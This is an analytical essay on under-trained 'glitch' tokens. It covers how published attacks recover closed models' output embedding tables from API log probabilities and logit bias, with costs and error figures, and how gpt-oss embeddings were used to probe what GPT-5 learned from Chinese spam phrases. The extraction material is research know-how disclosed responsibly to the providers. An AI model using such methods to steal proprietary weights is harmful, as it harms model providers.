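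The details support this explanation. The words in the prompt are all common, and changing them changes the output in a sensible way. For example, "see the story below" produces a story. The prompt also worked on Claude Opus 4.8. Tokenization may play some part, because the type of dash made a difference for at least one reader, but nobody in the discussion identified a token that Claude could not read or repeat.

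Readers had mixed success reproducing the effect. One got it in about 70 per cent of attempts. Another failed more than 30 times in Anthropic's app, then succeeded through the API. Others reported that the effect no longer appeared in the app. One reader compared accounts and suspected that Anthropic was routing them differently. Anyone testing for glitch tokens faces the same difficulty, so it is safer to use the API and record the exact model version and settings.

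The output might still contain clues about Claude's training data. Many of the conversations readers posted are about mental illness or an assistant that flatters its user, and one reader took this as a sign of late training focused on safety. Hruss replied that people tend to share the most striking examples, though Claude did seem to produce more of this material than usual. The supposed user messages also contain Claude's stylistic habits, such as frequent use of "genuinely", so they are not an unaltered sample of its training data.

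The same paper's reference for GPT-6 is a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop. Glitch tokens did cause repetition in OpenAI's older models, but strange output can also come from the software that runs a model, as it did when ChatGPT produced nonsense in February 2024. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes that fault to calculations that gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. To show that a token caused the GPT-6 loop, somebody would have to find the token in the prompt, split it, and show that the loop stops.

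## What returned probabilities reveal about hidden weights

A copying test shows whether a closed model wrote a string correctly, but not how close it came. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token. In 2024 two research teams showed that an outsider with enough of these probabilities can reconstruct much of a model's output embedding table. Land and Bartolo's output indicators are computed from that table, so in principle an outsider might rank a closed model's tokens without access to its weights.

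### Why the scores expose the output embeddings

A model scores token i by multiplying the token's output embedding wᵢ by the hidden state h. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and the vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings 2, −1 and 3. If h is 2, the scores are 4, −2 and 6, and if h is 5, they are 10, −5 and 15. Every set of scores is a multiple of (2, −1, 3), so an outsider who sees the scores can soon work out the ratios between the embeddings. But the outsider can't tell whether the embeddings are 2, −1 and 3 or twice as large, with hidden states half the size.

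In a real model the hidden state has d numbers, a few thousand at most in the models discussed here, while the vocabulary can have 100,000 entries or more. Let W be the table of output embeddings and let the columns of H be the hidden states for many different prompts. The scores are

S = WH = (WG)(G⁻¹H),

where G can be any invertible d × d matrix. However many prompts the outsider tries, at most d of the columns of S are independent, and counting them gives the model's width, d. A standard factorisation of S then gives WG. The matrix G remains unknown, because every choice of G produces the same scores.

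APIs return log probabilities instead of scores:

log pᵢ = wᵢ·h − log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h).

The last term is the same for every token, so subtracting the average log probability removes it and leaves (wᵢ − w̄)·h, where w̄ is the average output embedding. The outsider therefore recovers embeddings with their average subtracted. This makes little difference to finding under-trained tokens, since Land and Bartolo found about as many with the same subtraction as without it in most of the models they compared.

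### What the two teams recovered

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tried the method on six open models, where they could check the answers. In five, the width they found was correct or off by one. For GPT-2 small they found 757 instead of 768, because at ordinary precision its hidden states use only 757 directions. After using the real weights to find the best G, they measured a typical error of between 0.00003 and 0.0006 in the recovered weights, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised model. This confirms that the scores determine W up to G, but an outsider would still have to find G.

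OpenAI then gave the team permission to test five closed models. The API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens. By combining the two features, the team could work out the other tokens' probabilities.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Error in recovered weights | Cost of recovering the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
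| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the team not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. According to one passage in the paper, full recovery also worked on all five models, but the results table and the abstract support this only for ada and babbage.

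Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same principle in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from GPT-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. The data pointed to a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated 4,096 because faulty outputs can only raise the measured width and because widths are usually powers of two. The second reason is weak, since the widths of Babbage-002 (1,536) and GPT-2 XL (1,600) are not powers of two. OpenAI hasn't published the true figure, so the estimate remains unconfirmed.

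Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The paper doesn't detail those changes, but one defence it proposes is to refuse requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities, a combination that makes recovery about ten times cheaper. Removing probabilities altogether would not fully prevent recovery, because an outsider who can adjust scores can still slowly infer the probabilities from which token the model chooses. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that works once a company removes the adjustments too.

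### Whether the indicators survive

Neither paper searched the recovered embeddings for under-trained tokens, and no later study appears to have done so. The mathematics is therefore the only basis for judging whether such a search would work.

The difficulty is that the matrix G is unknown. Suppose a reference token known to be untrained has the output embedding (4, 1), and two other tokens, A and B, have the embeddings (4, −1) and (1, 2). The table shows what happens if G rotates the embeddings by a quarter turn, and what happens if it instead multiplies the second coordinate by four.

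| | True embeddings | After a quarter turn | After stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) | (4, 4) |
| A | (4, −1) | (1, 4) | (4, −4) |
| B | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (1, 8) |
| Norm of A | 4.12 | 4.12 | 5.66 |
| Norm of B | 2.24 | 2.24 | 8.06 |
| Cosine distance of A from reference | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Cosine distance of B from reference | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The rotation changes neither the norms nor the cosine distances. The stretch reverses both rankings, so B now looks less trained than A. An outsider can't detect the stretch from the scores. With the hidden state (1, 2), the true embeddings give scores of 6 for the reference, 2 for A and 5 for B, and the stretched embeddings give the same scores with the hidden state (1, 0.5). Applying the cosine indicator to the matrix that Carlini and colleagues recovered could therefore identify the wrong tokens.

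The indicator would work if the outsider could reduce G to a rotation, and Carlini and colleagues describe a way to do this. Most language models normalise the hidden state just before scoring, which places all hidden states on a sphere. In the example the sphere is a circle, and the stretch of the embeddings turns it into an ellipse four times as wide as it is tall. The outsider knows that the ellipse should be a circle, and so can work out from its shape how to undo the stretch.

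The calculation needs far more data than the basic method, however. A model of width d requires d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1 sets of scores. For a width of 4,096, that is about 8.4 million, while the basic method needs a little over 4,096. The computing time can grow with the sixth power of d. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the method on Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, and consider it prohibitive for large commercial models. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses the same ellipse to identify which model produced an output. It also treats the calculation as impractical rather than impossible, because the work grows only polynomially with the model's size, which gives far weaker protection than cryptography does.

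Even then, the result wouldn't exactly match Land and Bartolo's indicator. Normalisation usually ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned number, and an outsider can't separate these numbers from the output embeddings. If the numbers vary a lot, the cosine distances will differ from those computed from the actual embeddings.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest a shortcut: assume that all output embeddings have the same norm and look for a G that makes this true. They did not test it, and it could not work for a large model without further assumptions. Each token gives one equation, so a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096 would give 100,000 equations for about 8.4 million unknowns, and many different answers would fit. The assumption would also discard any information in the norms.

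A cruder comparison avoids the problem of G altogether. For two tokens i and j,

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h.

If two tokens have nearly equal output embeddings, the model gives them nearly equal probabilities in every context. Training moves the output embeddings of tokens absent from the training data in the same direction, so these tokens should have probabilities close to those of known untrained tokens, such as the bytes that never occur in valid text. To test this, an outsider would need prompts varied enough to reveal any differences, along with the probabilities of extremely unlikely tokens. The older APIs provided those probabilities only through adjusting the tokens' scores.

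Finlayson and colleagues also point out that the recovered space can be used to identify tokens the model can never rank first. Such a token's output embedding lies inside the region enclosed by the other embeddings, and it stays inside whatever G is. Being under-trained is a different property. Training pushes tokens absent from the training data away from the hidden states, so they may well lie on the edge of the region, where some hidden state could select them even if the model never produces that state. Finlayson and colleagues cite earlier work that found enclosed tokens to be rare in practice.

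None of these methods recovers the norms of the input embeddings, which Land and Bartolo use for most models. The input embeddings affect the scores only through all the layers in between, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method past the last layer. The output table would contain the input embeddings only in a model with tied embeddings.

Recovering the space could still help outsiders tell a repair from retraining. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the space changes even between successive saved versions of a small Pythia model. A repair like GlitchPatch, which only substitutes tokens in the input, would leave it unchanged. A changed space would therefore show that the company had altered the output embeddings. An unchanged space would be less informative, because the company could still have added a new hidden prompt or retrained only the other layers.

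### What the companies return now

Access to token probabilities has narrowed since 2024, and much of the evidence comes from customers' reports on the companies' forums. The evidence is clearest for OpenAI's older models that don't reason before answering. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that GPT-4.1 nano accepts a request for the 20 most likely tokens. The source code of AI SDK, a third-party library, gives 20 as OpenAI's maximum. In August 2026, OpenAI's API reference still listed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without a shutdown date.

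Reports conflict on whether the GPT-5 series returns probabilities. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post from January 2026, reports getting them from both models with reasoning turned off. By the spring, a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quoted an error message stating that reasoning models don't support them. The reasoning setting may explain the difference, or OpenAI may have changed the API. Neither thread covers GPT-6.

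The returned probabilities may also be incomplete. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user claims that OpenAI calculates them separately, in a way that hides special tokens. Nobody in the thread proves this, but if it is true, an outsider couldn't use reserved placeholders as reference tokens.

Google moved in the opposite direction for a time, announcing in July 2025 that Gemini would return probabilities through Vertex AI, its cloud service (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Three months later, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* still named OpenAI as the only major provider to offer them. By April 2026, users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that the feature had stopped working for the Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro previews, and one had lost it for Gemini 2.5 as well. The Gemini 2.5 loss may have been temporary or limited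 to some customers. By August, J_Kvt could still get probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Google's newer Interactions API also lacks the setting, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

Anthropic does not appear to return probabilities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Claude's API ignores requests for probabilities and score adjustments when they come through software written for OpenAI's models. The page covers only that route, but the 2025 paper describes OpenAI as the sole provider, which implies that Anthropic had no other route.

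### Applying the 1 per cent rule

If an API still returns probabilities, an outsider can apply Land and Bartolo's 1 per cent rule without reconstructing any weights. The output text alone shows only whether a token was the model's first choice.

A list of the top 20 tokens is usually enough to apply the rule. If the suspicious token is on the list, the outsider can read off its probability. If it is not, that probability can't exceed either the lowest one on the list or the total left over:

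p ≤ min(p₂₀, 1 − Σ pₖ), summed over the 20 listed tokens.

Suppose the model gives its first choice a probability of 97 per cent and the other 19 listed tokens 2.4 per cent in total. Any unlisted token then has at most 0.6 per cent, which is below the threshold at that position. If the list adds up to only 70 per cent and its last entry has 2 per cent, an unlisted token could be above or below the threshold. This should be uncommon in a copying task, where models tend to give one token most of the probability.

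The rule also catches the confident errors that Waligóra could miss in GPT-4, because a wrong token with nearly all the probability leaves almost none for the right one. Probabilities can reveal an under-trained token even when the model copies the text correctly. The model may write the string using several shorter tokens, which a text test would count as a success, while giving the single token almost no probability.

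The prompts would need some adjustment, because two of Land and Bartolo's three are written for a model that continues a passage, whereas a chat model replies to a message and may begin with a remark of its own. The outsider should therefore check that ordinary tokens of similar length get high probabilities in the same prompts. OpenAI's API once also returned probabilities for the tokens in the prompt, which would have avoided the problem, but in 2023 the company withdrew the combination of settings that allowed this.

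GPT-4.1 nano would be a good subject for such a test because it miscopied more than half of the Chinese spam tokens that Zhang and colleagues gave it. Its probabilities could separate the tokens it almost never produces from those that were only slightly less likely than another spelling, but no one appears to have published that comparison.

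## From gpt-oss to GPT-5: evidence from an open model with the same tokenizer

Outsiders can't read GPT-5's embeddings, but anyone can download those of gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025 in two sizes, 20b and 120b. *What does GPT-OSS tell us about OpenAI's training data?* (Finke, September 2025) used the gpt-oss embeddings to pick out suspicious tokens, then asked GPT-5 about those tokens through the API.

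This works because the models share a vocabulary. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss uses the o200k vocabulary of GPT-4o and o4-mini plus some tokens for its chat format, for a total of 201,088 tokens. GPT-5 also uses o200k.

The models' training data probably differs more than their tokenizers do. OpenAI did reuse GPT-4o's filters for hazardous content when it prepared gpt-oss's data, and *Introducing gpt-oss* describes later training stages similar to o4-mini's. But it also says gpt-oss was trained on mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of that text went into GPT-5. A finding from gpt-oss's weights can therefore only suggest something about GPT-5, and it has to be confirmed from GPT-5's own behaviour.

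### The tokens that never occurred

Finke computed the norm of each token's embedding in gpt-oss. About 936 tokens form a separate group with norms near 2. Nearly all are reserved placeholders, and the rest are thirteen single bytes and one odd five-byte token.

The bytes Finke lists are close to the expected ones, which are the thirteen values that never occur in valid UTF-8 (C0, C1 and F5 to FF in hexadecimal). The list has C4 and BF in place of C0 and C1, which is probably a slip, since C4 and BF both occur in ordinary text.

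The five-byte token, BE B3 E9 97 A8, is probably an intermediate fragment of the Chinese name for Macau, which is E6 BE B3 E9 97 A8 in UTF-8. The token lacks only the first byte. This explanation is simpler than Finke's. He reads the first two bytes as a character in an older Chinese encoding and the last three as a character in UTF-8, which together would mean "border gate".

The group contains no ordinary words or phrases and none of the Chinese spam. If any token that never occurred in gpt-oss's training would have stayed in this group, then every readable token in the vocabulary occurred in that training at least once.

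Finke thinks that weight decay shrank these 936 embeddings. Some readers objected that developers often exempt embeddings from decay, in which case the embeddings may simply have started out short. The norms can't settle this. Suppose the d numbers in each embedding start with a standard deviation of s, and decay leaves a fraction D of their size. The average norm and the spread of the norms are then

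average ≈ sD√d and standard deviation ≈ sD/√2.

Both depend only on the product sD. For gpt-oss, d is 2,880, so an average of 2 gives an sD of about 0.037. OpenAI could have started at 0.037 without decay, or at 1 with decay that removed 96 per cent. Finke suggests using the spread to estimate the starting values and the average to estimate the number of training steps, but this requires knowing s or D from another source. Under either explanation, the group shows what an unused embedding looks like in this model.

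### Why odd tokens have long embeddings

The standard indicator ranks tokens with short input embeddings as the least trained. But in gpt-oss, many of the strangest tokens have some of the longest embeddings. The longest belong to English tokens, including " accordingly" (length 246.7), " code" (243.7) and "The" (233.2). The non-ASCII tokens with the longest embeddings include words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, an adult-site phrase meaning "only fine things here" (212.4) and the lottery slogan "daily good lottery" (206.6).

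Finke offers two explanations for the English tokens, many of which are common in reasoning about code, but neither explains the lottery slogans. OpenAI may have trained the model on coding tasks last, while weight decay slightly shrank the embeddings of other tokens, or training may have made especially large updates to words used in reasoning.

One reader pointed out that the argument also assumes separate tables for input and output embeddings. Later work on the 120b model supports this assumption. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, reports that the largest singular value of its output table is 21.76. A matrix's largest singular value is the most by which it can stretch any vector, and no row can be longer than that:

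|wᵢ| ≤ σ₁ = 21.76.

Finke's norms are about ten times as large, so they must come from a separate input table. (Finke recalled using the 120b model too, but wasn't certain.)

*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) explains that an input embedding in a separate table gets a gradient only when its token occurs in training, so it can't grow longer otherwise. The embedding for "daily good lottery" has a norm of 206.6, about a hundred times that of the unused embeddings, which shows that the phrase occurred in training unless OpenAI copied gpt-oss's starting embeddings from an earlier model. In that case, the phrase might have occurred only in the earlier model's training.

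The output table gives the opposite impression. Miyashita scores each token v by adding up the sizes of its output embedding's components along the table's singular directions:

score(v) = Σₖ σₖ|Uᵥₖ|,

where σₖ is the kth singular value and Uᵥₖ is the token's share of that direction. The average score is 9.95. The lowest scores, about 0.63, belong to reserved placeholders, and a dense cluster of Chinese gambling and lottery phrases scores about 0.87. Judged by its output embeddings, gpt-oss hardly learned to write these phrases. Miyashita didn't prompt the model with them, and no one appears to have compared the two sets of numbers token by token.

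The two results are compatible if the phrases occurred in the training data, but rarely. OpenAI hasn't said how it trained gpt-oss, but many developers use Adam, which scales each update by the recent size of the gradients. With common settings (0.9 and 0.95), a gradient that arrives after a long gap moves each number in the embedding by about 5.8 times the learning rate in total, however small the gradient is. A token that occurs in every batch moves each number by roughly the learning rate at each step, even if the batch contains the token thousands of times. A few occurrences on similar spam pages could therefore lengthen a rare token's embedding considerably, because the updates would point in similar directions.

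Another possibility is that the phrases appeared in training text that gpt-oss never had to predict. In the later stages of training, developers usually train a model to predict only its own replies. A spam phrase in a user's message would then change the phrase's input embedding but would not teach the model to write it.

A third explanation is that embedding norms can fall as tokens become more common. In Qwen3.5-9B, Zhang and colleagues found that more frequent non-ASCII bytes tended to have shorter embeddings, with a rank correlation of −0.65. But this explanation doesn't fit gpt-oss well, since common tokens such as "The" and "This" have some of its longest embeddings.

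All three explanations remain untested. The reader who raised the question of separate tables also recommended experiments that change the embeddings directly, because many factors affect an embedding's norm. With gpt-oss, a researcher could reduce the norm of a lottery token's embedding and see whether the model handles the token better.

Finke also found that the odd tokens' embeddings are far from the centroid and more similar to one another than average. The distance adds no information beyond the vectors' length, because any vector that long is far from a centroid with a much smaller norm. The similarity, however, might explain why models confuse these tokens across languages. GPT-4o, for instance, mistook a Chinese token containing the name "Alexander" and one extra character for the Abkhaz word for "yes".

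### Asking GPT-5 about the tokens

Finke then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked five models to translate each one into English and name its language. Each model got four attempts per token. As a control, Finke asked Claude 4 the same questions, and it always answered correctly.

The published table has 49 rows. Counting them by score gives the following totals.

| Model | 4 of 4 correct | 2 or 3 correct | 1 correct | None correct |
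|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |

All five models got full marks on only two tokens. One is the name of a Chinese website for military enthusiasts, and the other is a phrase for classic adult-rated films. Every model failed every time on eleven rows.

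The tokens the models recognised tend to be complete phrases that could appear on many kinds of website, such as "free video watching" and "open an account on the official site". Several of the eleven failures are cut off mid-phrase, including "Beijing racing has" and "and winning the lottery every day". Some of these may be intermediate fragments, in which case those failures don't suggest that OpenAI removed the spam.

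Claude's success shows that a capable model can make sense of the phrases. But Claude has a different tokenizer and probably reads each phrase in several pieces, so its answers don't show how GPT-5 would respond if it also read them in pieces. Finke could have tested this by putting a space between two of the characters in a phrase, which would have split the token for GPT-5.

When scoring the answers, Finke counted "Japanese" as a correct language for a few ambiguous tokens, but doesn't say whether the translation also had to be right. If naming the language was enough, a model could have scored well on some tokens by guessing Chinese.

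### What success and failure show

Finke's main argument is that a model can explain a token it reads as one unit only if that token occurred in its training. An untrained embedding contains only its starting values, which carry no information about the token's meaning or spelling. When Finke asked GPT-5 about a phrase advertising free adult videos, it replied that the text was Chinese and had to do with watching something, and named some of the characters.

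This argument is sound if GPT-5 received the phrase as a single token. Finke checked the phrase's tokenization with an online tool, which can't show whether OpenAI's servers replace troublesome tokens with shorter ones. But GPT-5's many failures suggest that the servers don't replace most tokens of this kind.

A failure to explain a token is much weaker evidence. Suppose a model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time about a token it learned well, and 10 per cent of the time, by luck, about one it never saw. Four correct answers are then

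(0.9 / 0.1)⁴ = 6,561

times as likely for the learned token as for the unseen one. But a token that occurred only a few times might get a correct answer in 20 per cent of attempts. Four failures are then

(0.8 / 0.9)⁴ = 0.62

times as likely for that rare token as for an unseen one, so they barely help to tell the two apart. Successes would also be less conclusive if Finke scored only the language. If a model guessed "Chinese" half the time for unseen tokens, the first figure would drop from 6,561 to 10.5.

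With only four attempts per row, a score of zero can also happen by chance. A model that is right half the time gets all four wrong in 0.5⁴, or 6 per cent, of cases. Across 49 rows this would produce about three zeros. GPT-5 had 19, so most of its zeros reflect real difficulty, but we can't tell from the test which ones. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a score of zero is compatible with any true success rate up to 53 per cent.

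An invitation code for a gambling site appears twice in the table. In one row GPT-5 gets two or three answers right and gpt-oss-20b gets one, while in the other all five models score zero. The rows may be two tokens that differ only by a leading space, since the vocabulary contains many such pairs. If they are the same token, GPT-5 answered correctly in two or three of eight attempts, and anyone who saw only the row of zeros would conclude that it didn't know the token.

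Finke concludes that the tokens the models didn't recognise were unlikely to have been in the training data. Finke's own results give two reasons to doubt this. First, gpt-oss-20b got full marks on two tokens, one for a lottery site and one for an adult site, on which the larger gpt-oss-120b scored zero. OpenAI describes a single training dataset for both models. If both were trained on the same text, the larger model failed on tokens that were in its training data.

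Second, the phrase "color entertainment lottery" has an embedding norm of 207.7, so it almost certainly occurred in gpt-oss's training, yet neither gpt-oss model ever explained it correctly. If gpt-oss can fail to explain a phrase it was trained on, GPT-5 could too, so its failure to explain a phrase doesn't show that the phrase was absent from its training data.

When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that appears to mean "people". The related meaning suggests that GPT-5 had learned something about the Abkhaz token without learning to write it. A copying test would simply count this answer as a failure. This is only one example, and Finke relied on a dictionary for the translation.

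Outsiders usually find it very hard to tell whether a text was in a language model's training data. Jain and colleagues cite work in which many standard methods for detecting this did little better than chance on models trained on The Pile, and other work that attributes some reported successes to differences between the texts being compared. Finke's test avoids part of this difficulty because a model should have learned almost nothing about a token that wasn't in its training data. But the test can identify only a short phrase, and most disputes over training data concern whole documents.

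### What the open weights added

Finke used gpt-oss's weights to choose which tokens to ask GPT-5 about, and drew every conclusion about GPT-5 from its answers. The weights weren't essential for this, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues had already found hundreds of suitable Chinese tokens by reading the published vocabulary. Using the weights to rank tokens by embedding length would be more useful if tokens with long embeddings caused more trouble than other Chinese tokens. Finke tested only the 50 with the longest embeddings, so the results don't show whether they do.

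The weights are more valuable for interpreting the results. They show that a phrase occurred in gpt-oss's training even when gpt-oss can't explain it, and no prompt could reveal that. They also allow experiments that are impossible on GPT-5, such as changing only one embedding. The scripts for extracting the embeddings, counting GitHub results and running the translation test are public, so other researchers could repeat the work with more attempts and a comparison group.

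### Where the phrases could have come from

Finke first presented the result as evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. Some readers found this misleading, because such phrases may also appear elsewhere. Finke had also suggested GitHub as a source, after noticing that the recognised tokens returned more results in its code search. Some results were spam repositories, and others were blocklists for content filters.

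To test this, Finke compared the number of GitHub results for each token with the number of correct answers from the GPT models. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.448. With about 50 independent tokens, chance would produce a correlation this strong about once in a thousand tries. But the tokens aren't independent, since many are variants of the same few slogans.

As Finke acknowledges, phrases that are common on GitHub may simply be common everywhere. Let g be a token's rank by GitHub results, s its rank by correct answers and w its rank by frequency on the whole web. The correlation between g and s that remains after allowing for w is

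r(g, s | w) = (r_gs − r_gw r_sw) / √((1 − r_gw²)(1 − r_sw²)).

If the GitHub ranking correlated at 0.8 with frequency on the web, and web frequency correlated at 0.56 with correct answers, the numerator of the partial correlation would be 0.448 − 0.8 × 0.56 = 0. Web frequency would then account for the entire correlation between the GitHub ranking and correct answers. Finke didn't measure web frequency, and calls the evidence for GitHub weak.

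Filter lists are a plausible source, but probably not the only one. A bare list would teach a model that a phrase belongs with other banned phrases, but not what the phrase means. GPT-5 could name some of the characters in Finke's first example, even though the phrase is a single token and the model's input doesn't include the individual characters. It must have learned them from other text, such as an explanation of the phrase or a list that also included variants the tokenizer splits up.

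Readers mentioned other possible sources of spam, including hacked websites and the subtitles of pirated films, which often carry gambling advertisements. The training data may also have included discussion of the vocabulary itself. People began publishing GPT-4o's strange Chinese tokens in May 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-5, and some of this material is on GitHub. GPT-5 could have learned what the tokens mean from a translated list, which would also have added to Finke's search results.

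The outputs of other language models are a less likely source if those models share the o200k vocabulary, because such models seldom produce these tokens. A model with a different tokenizer could write the same phrases using several ordinary tokens. If OpenAI had trained on that text, its own tokenizer would have encoded each phrase as a single token.

We can learn more about a phrase's context from a model's mistakes than from a count of search results. Finke gives the example of a Japanese token meaning roughly "nameless if the wind blows", once the default username on baseball boards of the forum 2channel. When asked what it meant, GPT-4o-mini wrote about baseball. The phrase's literal meaning has nothing to do with the sport, so the training text probably connected the two. That text could still have been an article about the forum rather than posts from it.

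### Other pairs of open and closed models

No one appears to have repeated Finke's full comparison for another company. In the closest precedent, Land and Bartolo tested whether Mistral's closed models could copy tokens from open models, but didn't test what the closed models knew about those tokens.

Google's open Gemma models might help researchers study its closed Gemini models if Google confirmed that both use the same tokenizer. One reader tried many of Finke's examples on Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it handled most of them well, as expected of a model that doesn't use OpenAI's vocabulary. The Gemma models that Land and Bartolo examined use one table for both input and output embeddings, and *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* found that such a shared table closely resembles a separate output table. A long embedding in these models therefore wouldn't show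 that its token had occurred in the training data.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B would be a better starting point, because it has a separate input table with 243 padding rows that no text can select. Zhang and colleagues measured a typical norm of 0.228 for these rows and 0.93 for ordinary tokens. A researcher could use the padding rows to identify tokens that occurred in the open model's training, then ask the larger Qwen3.8-Max about the same tokens. The researcher would first need to check that the two models share a tokenizer, for example by comparing token counts on unusual strings.
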